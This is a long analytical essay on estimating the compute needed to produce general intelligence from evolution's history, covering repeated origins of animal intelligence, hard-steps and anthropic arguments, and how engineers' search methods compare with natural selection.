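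If this is right, elephants, dolphins and crows are weaker evidence than they seem. Their success and ours would have the same cause, and human observers could exist only on a planet where that cause had operated. The vertebrates would then count as closer to one event than to five. Octopuses would still be separate evidence, unless the extinction also made room for them in the sea. But two events lower the estimate by only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

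The fossil estimates behind this account are old, and the dates do not fit it very well, since the rise that Moravec places at 100 million years ago began more than 30 million years before the extinction. A flat average for all animals could also hide steady growth in a few small ones. Even if brains did stagnate, evolution might not yet have found something that larger brains required, in which case the late dates would still reflect the time evolution needed to find it.

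The compute a search needs depends partly on whether engineers could easily supply the shared cause. If a few dominant species had kept intelligence from evolving, a programmer could delete them, but even skipping the whole Mesozoic, which takes up 31% of neural history, would save less than 0.2 orders of magnitude of compute. If the cause was a slow build-up of better neurons, senses and bodies, engineers would have to find those too, or substitutes for them.

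*The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) used evolutionary time as a measure of difficulty. In Moravec's account, 300 million years separated the first neurons from worms, another 300 million separated worms from unintelligent vertebrates, and another 300 million separated those vertebrates from us. He compared these stages with electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980. By analogy, truly smart machines should have arrived by 2010. They did not, and the biological record had given no reason to expect one stage of evolution to correspond to 30 years of engineering. His three equal stages also suggest only a small saving, since an engineer who could start with an unintelligent vertebrate would still face a third of the time.

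### Different brains with similar abilities

Timing and failed lineages keep the estimate close to the whole-history total. The best case for a much lower estimate depends more on how differently the successful brains are built than on how often intelligence arose. If several very different designs work, workable designs may be common, and a search could find one after trying relatively few.

Repeated origins were central to Moravec's argument. He wrote that nature invented high intelligence "not once, but several times, as if to demonstrate how easy it was", and inferred that it develops naturally, without improbable leaps. The octopus was his most striking example. Its brain forms a ring around its oesophagus, and its eye, unlike a human eye, has no blind spot because the optic nerve joins the back of the retina. Yet in a film by Jacques Cousteau, an octopus saw a lobster inside a corked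 fishbowl, probed the bowl from various angles, then gripped the bowl with some arms and the cork with another, and pulled.

The case for counting birds as a separate design is weaker than Moravec thought. He said that birds do their most advanced learning with the Wulst and the hyperstriatum, which he described as areas absent from mammalian brains. Both areas belong to the pallium, as does the mammalian cortex, and birds and mammals may have inherited some of its circuits from their common ancestor, so they may have two versions of one design. The safest count of clearly different designs is two, one in octopuses and one in vertebrates, and the highest reasonable count is three.

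Finding two or three different designs does not show that a great many would work. If ten designs work and evolution is equally likely to find any of them, three independent searches would find three different designs 72% of the time. If a million designs work, they would almost always do so. Finding three different designs is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if a million designs work as if ten do. The result is strong evidence only against the idea that a single design works, since all the successful lineages would then share it.

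The compute a search needs depends on how often it comes across a workable design, not on how many such designs exist. A million designs are easy to find among a billion candidates and very hard to find among 1e30. The compute per origin already measures this for natural selection. Evolution produced only a handful of successful brains in 1e41 FLOP, however varied those brains are.

Even if evolution can easily find brains by changing genes, researchers could still find it hard to reach intelligence from the programs they know how to write. John McCarthy took roughly this view in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, where he suggested that the computers of 1976 might already be capable of human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. He thought the main shortage was of ideas, and knowing that octopuses also evolved intelligence does not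 provide those ideas.

#### Rare designs or rare demand

The argument is stronger when used to explain why so few lineages are clever. Workable designs may be hard to find, or they may be fairly easy to find but seldom worth having, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and most animals get by without one. Shulman and Bostrom hold that only a small portion of evolution's work on Earth was selection for intelligence. If so, most of the 1e41 FLOP did not go into searching for intelligence, and a search that rewarded it throughout could need far less compute.

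Similar abilities in different brains somewhat favour this second explanation. If intelligence depended on one rare arrangement of neurons, it would be surprising for both a mollusc and a vertebrate to evolve it from a worm with hardly any brain. Any lineage under strong enough selection for intelligence should evolve an arrangement that suits its body if many arrangements work. But the evidence would look much the same if those many workable arrangements were scattered thinly among a vast number of useless ones.

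A better test is whether lineages that needed intelligence usually evolved it. Moravec's account of mobility allows a rough version of this test, and the result is discouraging. Fish, amphibians and reptiles are large enough and move about, so on his theory they should have been under pressure to become clever. Yet by his own description, brain size changed little for hundreds of millions of years through the amphibian and reptile stages, which he called slow moving. Either mobility alone creates little pressure for intelligence, or the pressure existed and suitable designs were hard to find.

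The possible reduction depends on the share of all neural computation that took place where selection favoured greater intelligence. With five origins, a share of 1% would lower the estimate to 2e38 FLOP per origin, close to the compute estimated for the bird branch. A share of one in a million would lower it to 2e34 FLOP, as low as the estimate for the hominin branch. Nobody has measured this share, and it is hard to estimate from fossils, because a skull can show how large a brain was but not whether a slightly larger one would have helped the animal leave more descendants.

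## What repeated origins cannot tell us

Crows and octopuses are evidence of how hard it is to get from a worm to a clever animal, but not of how hard it was to evolve the worm or to get from a clever animal to a human. If either of those steps took extraordinary luck, a rerun of evolution could need far more than 1e41 FLOP, no matter how many times clever animals evolved from worms.

### Three stretches of neural history

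The human lineage's splits from octopuses and from chimpanzees divide the history that led to the human brain into three periods. Cotra's estimate assumes a constant rate of computation, so each period's share of the 1e41 FLOP equals its share of the time.

| Stretch | Period (million years ago) | Share of computation | FLOP | Known origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: first neurons to the human-octopus ancestor | 600 to 560 | 7% | 7e39 | One |
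| Repeated: simple worm to flexible problem-solving | 560 to 6 | 92% | 9.2e40 | Three to six |
| Human: ape-like to human-level ability | 6 to 0 | 1% | 1e39 | One |

Repeated origins therefore bear on most of the computation. But the amount of computation in a stretch of evolution is a poor guide to how difficult that stretch was, because even one that took little computation may include the least likely step.

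The boundaries are also less firm than they look. Only the octopus lineage split from ours as early as 560 million years ago. Without the octopus, the shared stretch would last until the split between birds and mammals, and its share would rise from 7% to 47%. Even with the octopus, the share would rise to 44% if neurons were a billion years old. The human stretch would be longer if our ancestors could already solve problems as flexibly as a crow well before they split from chimpanzees.

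### If most planets fail

If only a fraction p of Earth-like planets ever produce human-level intelligence, an engineer rerunning evolution would need 1/p runs on average. The expected compute would be the total for evolution's whole history divided by p.

| Planets that succeed | Expected compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| All | 1e41 |
| 1 in 5 | 5e41 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1e44 |
| 1 in a million | 1e47 |
| 1 in 1e20 | 1e61 |
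| 1 in 10^1000 (the Hard Intelligence world) | 10^1041 |

Dividing the compute estimate by five origins of intelligence lowers it by a factor of five, but even a little bad luck would cancel that reduction, for example if intelligence evolves on only one planet in five.

We can't infer p from Earth's success, because of the observation selection effect. How much weight we should give to the possibility that p is tiny depends partly on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main answers with a thought experiment. In it, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

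The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the random-sample rule behind the echolocation example. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails, so if you find yourself in one of those rooms, the probability of heads under SSA is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is itself evidence for tails, by a hundred to one, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely under SIA.

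Applied to evolution, SSA gives no reason to prefer a large p to a small one. SIA makes a world where intelligence evolves on most planets 10^1000 times as likely as the Hard world. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence favoured the Hard world by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against one cent that we don't live in the Hard world.

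However, SIA does not show that p is close to one. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would find that their own evolution took 4.5 billion years, as ours did. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. A success rate of one in a thousand would fit that conclusion and put the estimate at 1e44 FLOP. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any positive initial probability to the world containing infinitely many observers like us should be certain that it does. Anyone who rejects SIA for such reasons has to look for clues in the evolutionary record.

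### What the timing shows

One clue is how long evolution took. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared how long intelligence took to evolve on Earth with how long the Sun would keep Earth habitable. He thought the two periods were unrelated, yet they differed by only about a factor of two.

Carter argued that the average time intelligence takes to evolve is far longer than the Sun's lifetime. If it were much shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet, and if it were about the same, that would be a strange coincidence. With a far longer average, intelligence would never evolve on most planets, and where it did, it would tend to evolve late. Carter suggested that our ancestors had passed through one or two hard steps, meaning transitions whose expected waiting time exceeds the habitable period. His candidates were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral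 development".

The economist Robin Hanson used lock-picking to show what hard steps would look like in hindsight. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only from those who finish. For them, the two easy locks take about as long as usual, but the three hard ones each take roughly 0.2 to 0.3 hours. A lock that normally takes a million years would also appear to take about that long. The time left over tends to be about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

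Earth's remaining habitable time limits how many hard steps there could have been. About 1.1 billion of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years are left, so the steps were finished within the first 80% of the period. If N hard steps all finish within the habitable period, the chance that they finish that early is 0.8^N. With seven hard steps, only 21% of planets that complete every step in time would do so as early as Earth did. With hundreds, almost none would, so Earth is very unlikely to have needed that many.

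Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A rough calculation supports this inference. If evolution took seven hard steps over 4.4 billion years, with the last at the end and the other six at random times before it, the chance that any of those six fell in the final 6 million years is about 0.8%.

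This rules out a long run of lucky breaks between apes and humans, but it allows one. As the lock example shows, we cannot tell from the timing whether that step was slightly hard or practically impossible. Convergence gives no evidence about it either.

### Erdil's correction

Erdil raised the problem of failed planets in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* and at first saw no way to limit it. In an infinite universe, intelligence would evolve somewhere no matter how small p was, so the multiplier could be arbitrarily large.

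In a reply that Ahuja and Schmidt attribute to him, the AI researcher John Schulman (not Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author) suggested that dividing by p is too pessimistic. He wrote that many independent runs are much less useful than one run as long as all of them combined. For example, suppose a task has two steps that must happen in order, each with a 1% chance per hour. One continuous run takes 200 hours on average, but separate one-hour runs succeed only about once in 20,000 attempts, because both steps have to happen within the same hour. On a real planet, intelligence has to evolve before the star makes the planet uninhabitable, but an engineer can keep a simulated planet running and preserve each step once it has happened.

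Erdil then estimated the size of the effect with Hanson's model of civilisations that expand until they are visible from far away. The model, described in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), assumes that the chance of advanced life appearing within a time T grows as T^N while that chance is small, where N is the number of hard steps. Doubling the time therefore multiplies the chance by about a thousand if there are ten steps and by two if there is one.

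Hanson estimated that expanding civilisations start about a billion light years apart. Erdil took this to mean roughly one success per 1e20 planets in ten billion years. Evolution on a single planet would have to run 1e20^(1/N) times as long, or 20/N orders of magnitude longer, to have about even odds of success. The table applies this factor to the whole-history total.

| Hard steps | Correction (orders of magnitude) | Corrected total (FLOP) |
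|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1e61 |
| 2 | 10 | 1e51 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 5e47 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2e44 |
| 10 | 2 | 1e43 |

Erdil used about ten steps, which gave a factor of 100. His formula leaves out some smaller terms, and a fuller calculation for ten equally hard steps gives about 200. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise his correction as zero to six orders of magnitude, for a range of 1e41 to 1e47 FLOP. The top of that range roughly corresponds to three hard steps, the lowest number they consider plausible on Hanson's model. Starting from Erdil's own bound of 1e45 FLOP would instead give 1e45 to 1e51.

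The bottom of the range, no correction at all, depends on Erdil's suggestion that everything important to general intelligence may have evolved in the last 10 million years. On Hanson's model, hard steps should be about 300 million years apart, so the change from apes to humans happened too quickly to have been one. Erdil was unsure about this, and Shulman and Bostrom's limit of one hard step is safer than his limit of zero. His argument works if only apes could take the step, because then the wait for it began when apes appeared. But if any sufficiently clever animal could have taken it, many lineages may have failed to do so over a much longer period before our ancestors happened to succeed.

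The size of the correction is also uncertain. The figure of one success in 1e20 includes any barriers that still lie between us and a civilisation that spreads across space, so it may overstate how lucky we have been so far. It also includes luck that engineers can ignore, such as the origin of life. The correction is not very sensitive to the number of planets. With six steps, a thousandfold error in Hanson's figure would change it by only half an order of magnitude.

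The correction could also be much too small, because the formula assumes that the steps were about equally hard. If almost all the improbability came from one step in the evolution of brains, a longer run would help little, and the correction would approach the 20 orders of magnitude in the first row.

### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, dispute Carter's original reasoning for hard steps. The final version appeared in *Science Advances* in February 2025. Dan Mills says in Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets* that the transitions behind human existence "may not have been hard or unlikely in the available time".

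Carter saw no reason for a long delay before intelligent observers appeared if intelligence was easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues propose that conditions on Earth caused the delay. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, judging by the highest permanent settlements, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed. If each major transition had to wait for suitable conditions and then followed fairly quickly, humans would arrive late even if no step was improbable.

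They also explain why a transition that happened only once need not have been unlikely:

- Later extinctions may have erased other origins. Three known species of the amoeba *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures separately from the ancestors of plants, roughly 100 million years ago. If such a small group had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably never know.
- The first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from following, by taking the available resources or by changing the environment.

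Humans may be an example of the second case. Several hominins, or even several primates, could have been evolving toward human-level intelligence before our species displaced them, though researchers still debate whether humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Shulman and Bostrom had similarly noted that human technology has caused mass extinctions and that our species now holds the role of dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach human-level intelligence usually prevents others from reaching it, most civilisations will be the only one on their planet even where the step is easy.

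The fact that only one species has reached human-level intelligence is weak evidence that the step is hard, because humans may be preventing other species from taking it. But humans could not have done so before they existed. If birds, octopuses or other mammals had crow-like abilities for tens of millions of years, something else must explain why none of them went further. Dolphins may have been limited partly by their lack of hands, but most of the other clever animals can handle objects.

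Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and part of their account can be combined with it. Suppose that human-level intelligence became possible 400 million years ago, when oxygen levels became high enough, and that Earth has another billion habitable years. Human-level intelligence would then have arrived 29% of the way through the available period. One hard step would be completed that early 29% of the time, two would be completed 8% of the time, and three only 2% of the time. On these assumptions, the evolution of nervous systems over the last 400 million years probably included no more than one or two hard steps, though each could still have been extremely improbable.

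In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any particular transition may have been waiting for the right conditions, but he objects that Mills and colleagues leave two facts unexplained. First, the major transitions are spread fairly evenly over Earth's history, with gaps about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps predict this pattern, and he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence without them. Second, the universe looks empty, so something must make visible civilisations extremely rare.

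Hanson sees "try-once" steps as one way to explain the emptiness without hard steps. In a try-once step, a system such as a planet settles permanently into one of several states, only some of which allow further progress.

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) argues that the origins of the genetic code and symbolic language were both hard transitions. In each case, the code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. The genetic code, for instance, specifies the molecules that read it. Both parts have to emerge together and keep each other stable despite noise and the resources they require. The paper uses game theory to argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a bottleneck, but it presents the overall account as a conjecture.

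Prokopenko and colleagues disagree with Mills and colleagues largely about whether human intelligence differs from animal intelligence in degree or in kind. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative study that found no higher cognitive ability in humans that lacks precursors in other animals. Prokopenko and colleagues stress that animal signals mostly concern the signaller's present situation, while human language can refer to absent or imaginary things and embed phrases within phrases without limit. If they are right, repeated origins give no evidence about the hardest part of the evolution of intelligence, because symbolic language arose only in the human lineage.

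### Luck in the common ancestor

All the clever lineages descend from the same worm, so they all started with any lucky features its nervous system had. Carl Shulman sets out three possibilities in his slides. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm like that, the step from a crow or chimpanzee to a human may be hard, or the worm may have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. Observers would find clever animals in all three cases.

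Eyes show that an ancestor can contribute a lot to later traits in ways that aren't obvious. Humans, octopuses and fruit flies have very different eyes, which evolved largely separately. But they all detect light with proteins called opsins and use some of the same regulatory genes, such as PAX6, which their common ancestor, a worm, already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure genetic or physiological feature of this worm may also have been essential to later intelligence and extraordinarily unlikely to evolve. They also note that nervous systems evolved only once.

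However, a feature that all eyes share was not necessarily hard to evolve, and a machine may not need it. A digital camera, for example, detects light without opsins. The worry is more serious for neurons, because AI designers may need to reproduce whatever makes them work. Shulman and Bostrom observe that computer models of single neurons predict their behaviour impressively well, which is evidence against an undiscovered mechanism, but they allow that the models may miss something subtle.

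They also warn that a clever animal's brain may work in a way that cannot scale up to human level. A chess program beats people at chess, but its methods do not easily extend to other tasks. If the brains of crows or octopuses have similar limits, their evolution shows little about how hard it is to produce a human mind. The comparison is imperfect, since a crow that makes tools, hides food and deceives rivals has a much wider range of abilities than a chess program. But that range doesn't guarantee that a larger version of the crow's brain would reach human-level intelligence.

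The human lineage does little to settle this. Worden argues that our brains grew mainly by adding more of the same circuits, which suggests that the primate design scaled well. But human observers could only have descended from a lineage whose brains scaled, so good evidence would require a second such lineage, and there isn't one.

The most troubling case combines a shared ancestor with a step that evolution can try only once. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that few of the possible designs can ever lead to human-level intelligence. Whichever design comes first spreads everywhere and leaves no room for a better one. Suppose that one planet in 10,000 gets a good design. All the animals there would inherit it, so intelligence could still evolve in separate lineages, as it did in octopuses and crows, and the timing would look ordinary. Observers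 there could not detect their luck from convergence or timing, yet rerunning evolution until it produced human-level intelligence would take 1e45 FLOP on average.

### What each kind of luck would cost

Dividing the total by p assumes that every failed run has to restart from the beginning. An engineer could instead save the simulation once it contained apes and rerun only the evolution from apes to humans. Suppose this last step succeeds once in a thousand tries. Starting from the first neurons each time would take 1e44 FLOP on average. Reaching the apes once and then rerunning the final 6 million years a thousand times, at 1e39 FLOP each, would take about 1.1e42 FLOP.

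The compute needed would be lower still if only the hominin branch had to be rerun, at roughly 2e34 to 2e35 FLOP per run. Another 1e41 FLOP would then be enough for between 500,000 and 5 million runs. On that assumption, luck in the hominin branch would greatly raise the total only if that step succeeded less often than about once in a million runs.

Saving the simulation would help much less if the luck occurred during the lineages' shared history. A worm whose nervous system can never lead to human-level intelligence may look just like one whose nervous system can. The engineer might be able to tell them apart only after simulating the remaining 93% of neural history, so each failure would use nearly the full 1e41 FLOP.

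## How far engineers can undercut natural selection

Dividing evolution's 1e41 FLOP among several origins of intelligence lowers the estimate by less than one order of magnitude, and the result still assumes a search that works like natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom list several inefficiencies in natural selection that they think a programmer could avoid fairly easily while still using an evolutionary algorithm, and most AI developers now use a different method.

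### Where natural selection wastes effort

Much of natural selection acts on traits that have little to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of the arms race between immune systems and parasites, in which each side has to keep changing just to hold its position. Even where intelligence helps, a better brain may use more energy or take longer to mature, and in a very dangerous place an animal may die before it benefits from its extra learning ability. When selection is weak, an improvement spreads slowly, which delays every later improvement that builds on it.

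A programmer can score candidates on intelligence alone and keep them alive long enough to learn. They can also design the test to favour abstract reasoning over fast instincts or sharp eyesight. But if someone has already lowered the compute estimate because most animals had little need for intelligence, lowering it again because programmers can select for intelligence would count the same reduction twice.

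Luck is another source of waste. Cotra notes that the genetic fitness signal in nature was often very noisy, since a well-designed animal can still drown or starve. Suppose a mutation raises an animal's chance of surviving to breed from 50% to 51%. An observer would need about 20,000 animals with the mutation and 20,000 without it to distinguish the effect from chance at two standard errors. If we assume the same mutation raises the average score on a well-designed test by half a standard deviation, 32 animals in each group would be enough, about 600 times fewer.

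Chance also slows natural selection, whereas a programmer can keep a beneficial mutation the first time it arises. By a standard result in population genetics, a new mutation with a 2% advantage has only about a 4% chance of spreading, so it has to arise about 25 times on average before it does.

A third problem is population size, which depends on how many animals an ecological niche can feed. Cotra thinks populations were probably far too large for an efficient search. Suppose the 1e21 nematodes belong to a million species of 1e15 worms each. Reducing each species to a million worms would cut nematode computation by nine orders of magnitude and still leave every lineage in the search.

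The saving on the whole total would be much smaller, because larger animals are already less numerous. Fifty billion birds in roughly 10,000 species is an average of about five million per species, so a limit of one million would reduce their computation only fivefold. If large mobile animals account for 1e40 FLOP, as guessed earlier, and have populations like those of birds, the total would fall to about 2e39 FLOP, a saving of 1.7 orders of magnitude. A limit of 100,000 per species, similar to the lower figure assumed for early hominins, would save 2.7 orders of magnitude.

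Shulman and Bostrom also point out that evolution keeps producing mutations that have reliably killed their carriers before. Avoiding these mutations would save less computation than one might expect, since many of the carriers die as embryos, before their brains have done much computation. More importantly, evolution does not use statistical similarities between mutations. An engineer who sees ten changes to the same component fail can try a different component, whereas mutations occur regardless of how earlier ones turned out.

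Finally, evolution can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a very different design would be much better. The blind spot in the vertebrate eye may be an example, since rewiring the eye would probably take many steps, some of which would harm the animal's sight.

The difficulty of escaping a local optimum depends on population size. Suppose an improvement needs two mutations that are each fatal alone, and each arises in one birth in 1e8. Both then arise together in one birth in 1e16. In a species of 1e15 worms, this happens about every ten generations, but in a species of five million birds it takes about two billion generations. An engineer who knows which two changes are needed can make both at once. If the engineer doesn't know, Shulman and Bostrom suggest adjusting how widely the search explores or setting a smooth series of increasingly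 difficult tests.

This example also shows why the savings don't simply multiply. Cutting each worm species to a million individuals would save computation, but the double mutation would then appear only once in 1e10 generations.

#### Shorter tests

A test of competence might also take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain throughout its life. Replacing a 32-year human life with a one-hour test would reduce the compute needed by 5.4 orders of magnitude.

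However, some abilities may show only in long tests. Learning a profession takes years, and an hour-long test may reveal little about who will do it well. Cotra considers this one of the biggest uncertainties in her estimates for neural networks. One of her models assigns a fraction q of the training to skills that take about a second, the same fraction of what remains to the next-longest skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective length of a test is then 4.4 years if q is 0.2, but only 15 minutes if q is 0.8. These lengths differ by about five orders of magnitude, and she did not know which value of q was closer to the truth.

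### How large the total saving could be

Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for estimating how much less compute engineers would need than natural selection. They wrote that the reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that the argument from evolutionary algorithms might require as many as 30.

Shulman and Bostrom's three reductions, of 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude, would lower Cotra's total to 1e36, 1e31 and 1e16 FLOP. The last figure is not believable, because by Cotra's estimate a human brain performs 1e16 FLOP in ten seconds, which is hardly long enough to test one candidate. But Shulman and Bostrom started from a range whose top converts to about 3e51 FLOP, and 25 orders of magnitude below that is about 3e26. A very large reduction is therefore plausible only if the starting figure is also very large.

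Cotra believed that engineers could improve on evolution, but she left her median at 1e41 FLOP partly to make up for computation she had not counted. Any estimate that lowers this median to reflect engineers' improvements should therefore first add the uncounted computation.

She was also confident enough in engineers to give only about a 10% chance that training transformative AI with the methods of 2020 would take more computation than the evolution anchor implies. She thought 25% was defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, considered evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he cut the weight of the evolution anchor from 10% to 3%, without changing its FLOP figure.

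However, Cotra cites a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, which found that human technologies tended to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts, and to use one to three orders of magnitude more energy. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers will build a more efficient brain. It is weaker evidence about how hard it is to find a design, since people invented aeroplanes far faster than evolution produced birds, even though aeroplanes can't grow themselves as birds do.

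In Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Christiano estimates that modern chess algorithms could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's spending on compute, a saving of 1.7 orders of magnitude from about twenty years of progress. But he adds that programmers basically cannot scale the old algorithms up to modern standards of play. A better method can therefore save far more compute on a task that the old method could barely do than on one it could already do.

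### Gradient descent and selection

Evolution and modern AI training differ most in how much information each test provides. AI developers mostly train neural networks by gradient descent, which moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error.

Testing a simple network with 1e11 parameters, about the size of the language model GPT-3, takes about 2e11 FLOP, because each parameter is used for about one multiplication and one addition. If engineers had to find the best direction by trial and error, changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the test, they would need 1e11 more tests, or about 2e22 FLOP.

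Backpropagation gets the same information by working backwards from the error, using the chain rule to calculate how much each parameter contributed. This takes roughly twice as much computation as the test itself, so running the test and finding all 1e11 directions takes about 6e11 FLOP in total. For this one step, trial and error needs about 30 billion times as much computation as backpropagation.

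The number of offspring an animal leaves does not show which of its genes helped it reproduce. Sex helps, because it puts each gene in many combinations. In MacKay's model, where each position in the genome is either good or bad, selection could rework 1e8 positions in tens of thousands of generations. Even with only a thousand animals per generation, that takes tens of millions of lives. If an engineer could write fitness in this model as a formula, a single gradient would show the better setting for every position.

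Animals have no such formula. Computing a gradient requires a known, smooth function from each parameter to the score, and a gene's effect on survival, which depends on how the body grows, is neither known nor smooth. Gradient descent also makes only small changes, so it can get stuck in local optima, as evolution does. Cotra thought a search space might contain a transformative model surrounded by so many bad local optima that no available method could find it. People also still choose the network's structure, training data and goal largely by experiment, and the final training run's compute does not include those experiments.

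Training also provides feedback far more often than natural selection does. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, and training compares every prediction with the real text. Cotra notes that GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. If each token supplied just one useful bit, GPT-3 received 3e11 bits, about 500 times as many as selection could have added since the first neurons at one bit per generation. But much of that information concerned facts and phrasing, so the ratio does not measure progress towards intelligence.

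### What trained systems have cost

Cotra compared evolution with AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II at a professional level. Its training took about 1e23 FLOP, which she equated to less than one second of evolutionary history. If AI training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. She took its actual abilities as evidence that training AI would need far less computation than evolution used.

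The table extends her comparison, using her estimate of 1e25 FLOP/s for all animal brains combined. The figure for Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, is the largest published estimate of training compute.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Equivalent time for all animal brains |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | 1e23 | 0.01 seconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1e25 | 2 seconds |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | 50 seconds |
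| Hypothetical model with 100 times the compute of Grok 4 | 5e28 | 83 minutes |

The leading language models of 2026 can write and debug long programs, solve very hard math problems and work for hours on a computer with little help. The whole-history total is 200 trillion times Grok 4's training compute, or 14.3 orders of magnitude more. Developers seldom publish how much compute their newest models used, but as the last row shows, even a hundredfold increase over Grok 4 would hardly affect the comparison.

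This does not mean that engineers have beaten evolution by that factor at producing general intelligence, since no AI system has yet met Cotra's threshold for transformative AI. The abilities of AI systems and animals are also hard to compare. AlphaStar used about as much computation per second as a honeybee's brain, and Cotra thought it seemed about as impressive as a honeybee. Alexander replied, "Impressive at what?" AlphaStar could play StarCraft, which a bee cannot, but it could not find flowers or feed a colony.

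The comparison is strongest for abilities that natural selection also favoured. Cotra mentions recognising objects and controlling movement, which were under strong selection in animals and on which AI had made substantial progress with vastly less computation. Language and programming are weaker evidence because selection had little or no time to improve animals at them.

### What the models inherited

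The main objection to these comparisons is that language models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolved and whose culture had accumulated knowledge for thousands of years. On this view, evolution had already done most of the search, and the models copied the results.

If people wrote GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens at about one per second, their brains performed 3e26 FLOP while writing. That is about a thousand times the compute used to train GPT-3, and not far below the compute used to train Grok 4. The estimate leaves out everything the writers had to learn before they could write, and the evolution of their brains.

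Engineers who want to build AGI already have human-written text, so they don't need to repeat evolution's computation. But the relatively small amount of compute needed to train language models does not show that intelligence could arise from scratch with so little search. By the strictest accounting, evolution's 1e41 FLOP counts toward every human invention, including gradient descent.

Systems that learn without human examples provide a better test. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, started with the rules of Go and random moves, and improved only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Superhuman play therefore did not require human games, and training took very little computation compared with evolution. OpenAI Five also learned the team game Dota 2 by playing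 against itself. AlphaStar is not such a system, because it began by imitating recorded games between people.

These results answer only part of the objection. Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a board that a computer can simulate with very little computation, and the engineers chose a program suited to such games. No comparable system has developed broad intelligence from self-play alone. Self-play shows that engineers can do without human examples when they have a good simulator and a reliable score, but evolution had to produce animals that could cope in a world with neither.

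A second reply is that the models' training already includes learning some of what children inherit. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with expectations about faces, language, the edges of objects and simple physics, which a model has to learn or its designers have to build in. She estimated that GPT-3's training data amounted to about 100 human lifetimes of reading, while OpenAI Five had 200 lifetimes of experience and AlphaStar 10,000. Some of this extra experience may make up for the missing inheritance. If so, that took thousands of lifetimes at most, compared with at least 6e29 nematode lives. But a model that learns about faces or sentence structure from human data is still learning from what evolved brains produced.

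Language models can also go beyond the human text they learned from. Developers now train them further on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check answers that no person wrote. This weakens the claim that the models can only repeat what people already know. They still depend on human text, though, because they need a good deal of knowledge from it before they can produce answers worth checking.

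### Evolutionary methods in current AI

Some researchers still use evolution directly, but they usually combine it with models already trained by gradient descent. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a population of computer programs, scores each automatically and uses a language model to rewrite the better ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969.

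The language model supplies the mutations, and because it has learned from a great deal of code, its changes are far more sensible than random edits. This is a practical way to use the statistical similarities that natural selection ignores. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples from its language model, whereas an earlier system, FunSearch, had used millions. That is about three orders of magnitude fewer samples, but the saving in FLOP may be smaller because a larger model uses more computation per sample. A full comparison with natural selection would also have to include the compute used to train the language model.

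Evolution strategies are a simpler method for adjusting a network's parameters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes the steps. The program makes several copies of a model, adds different random changes to the parameters of each, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original model towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly:

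new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × average of (standardised score × random change)

The method needs only ordinary tests, not backpropagation, but it appears hopeless for large models. If a model has 1e9 parameters and the program tries 100 random changes, those changes span only a ten-millionth of the possible directions, so most of the true gradient will lie outside them.

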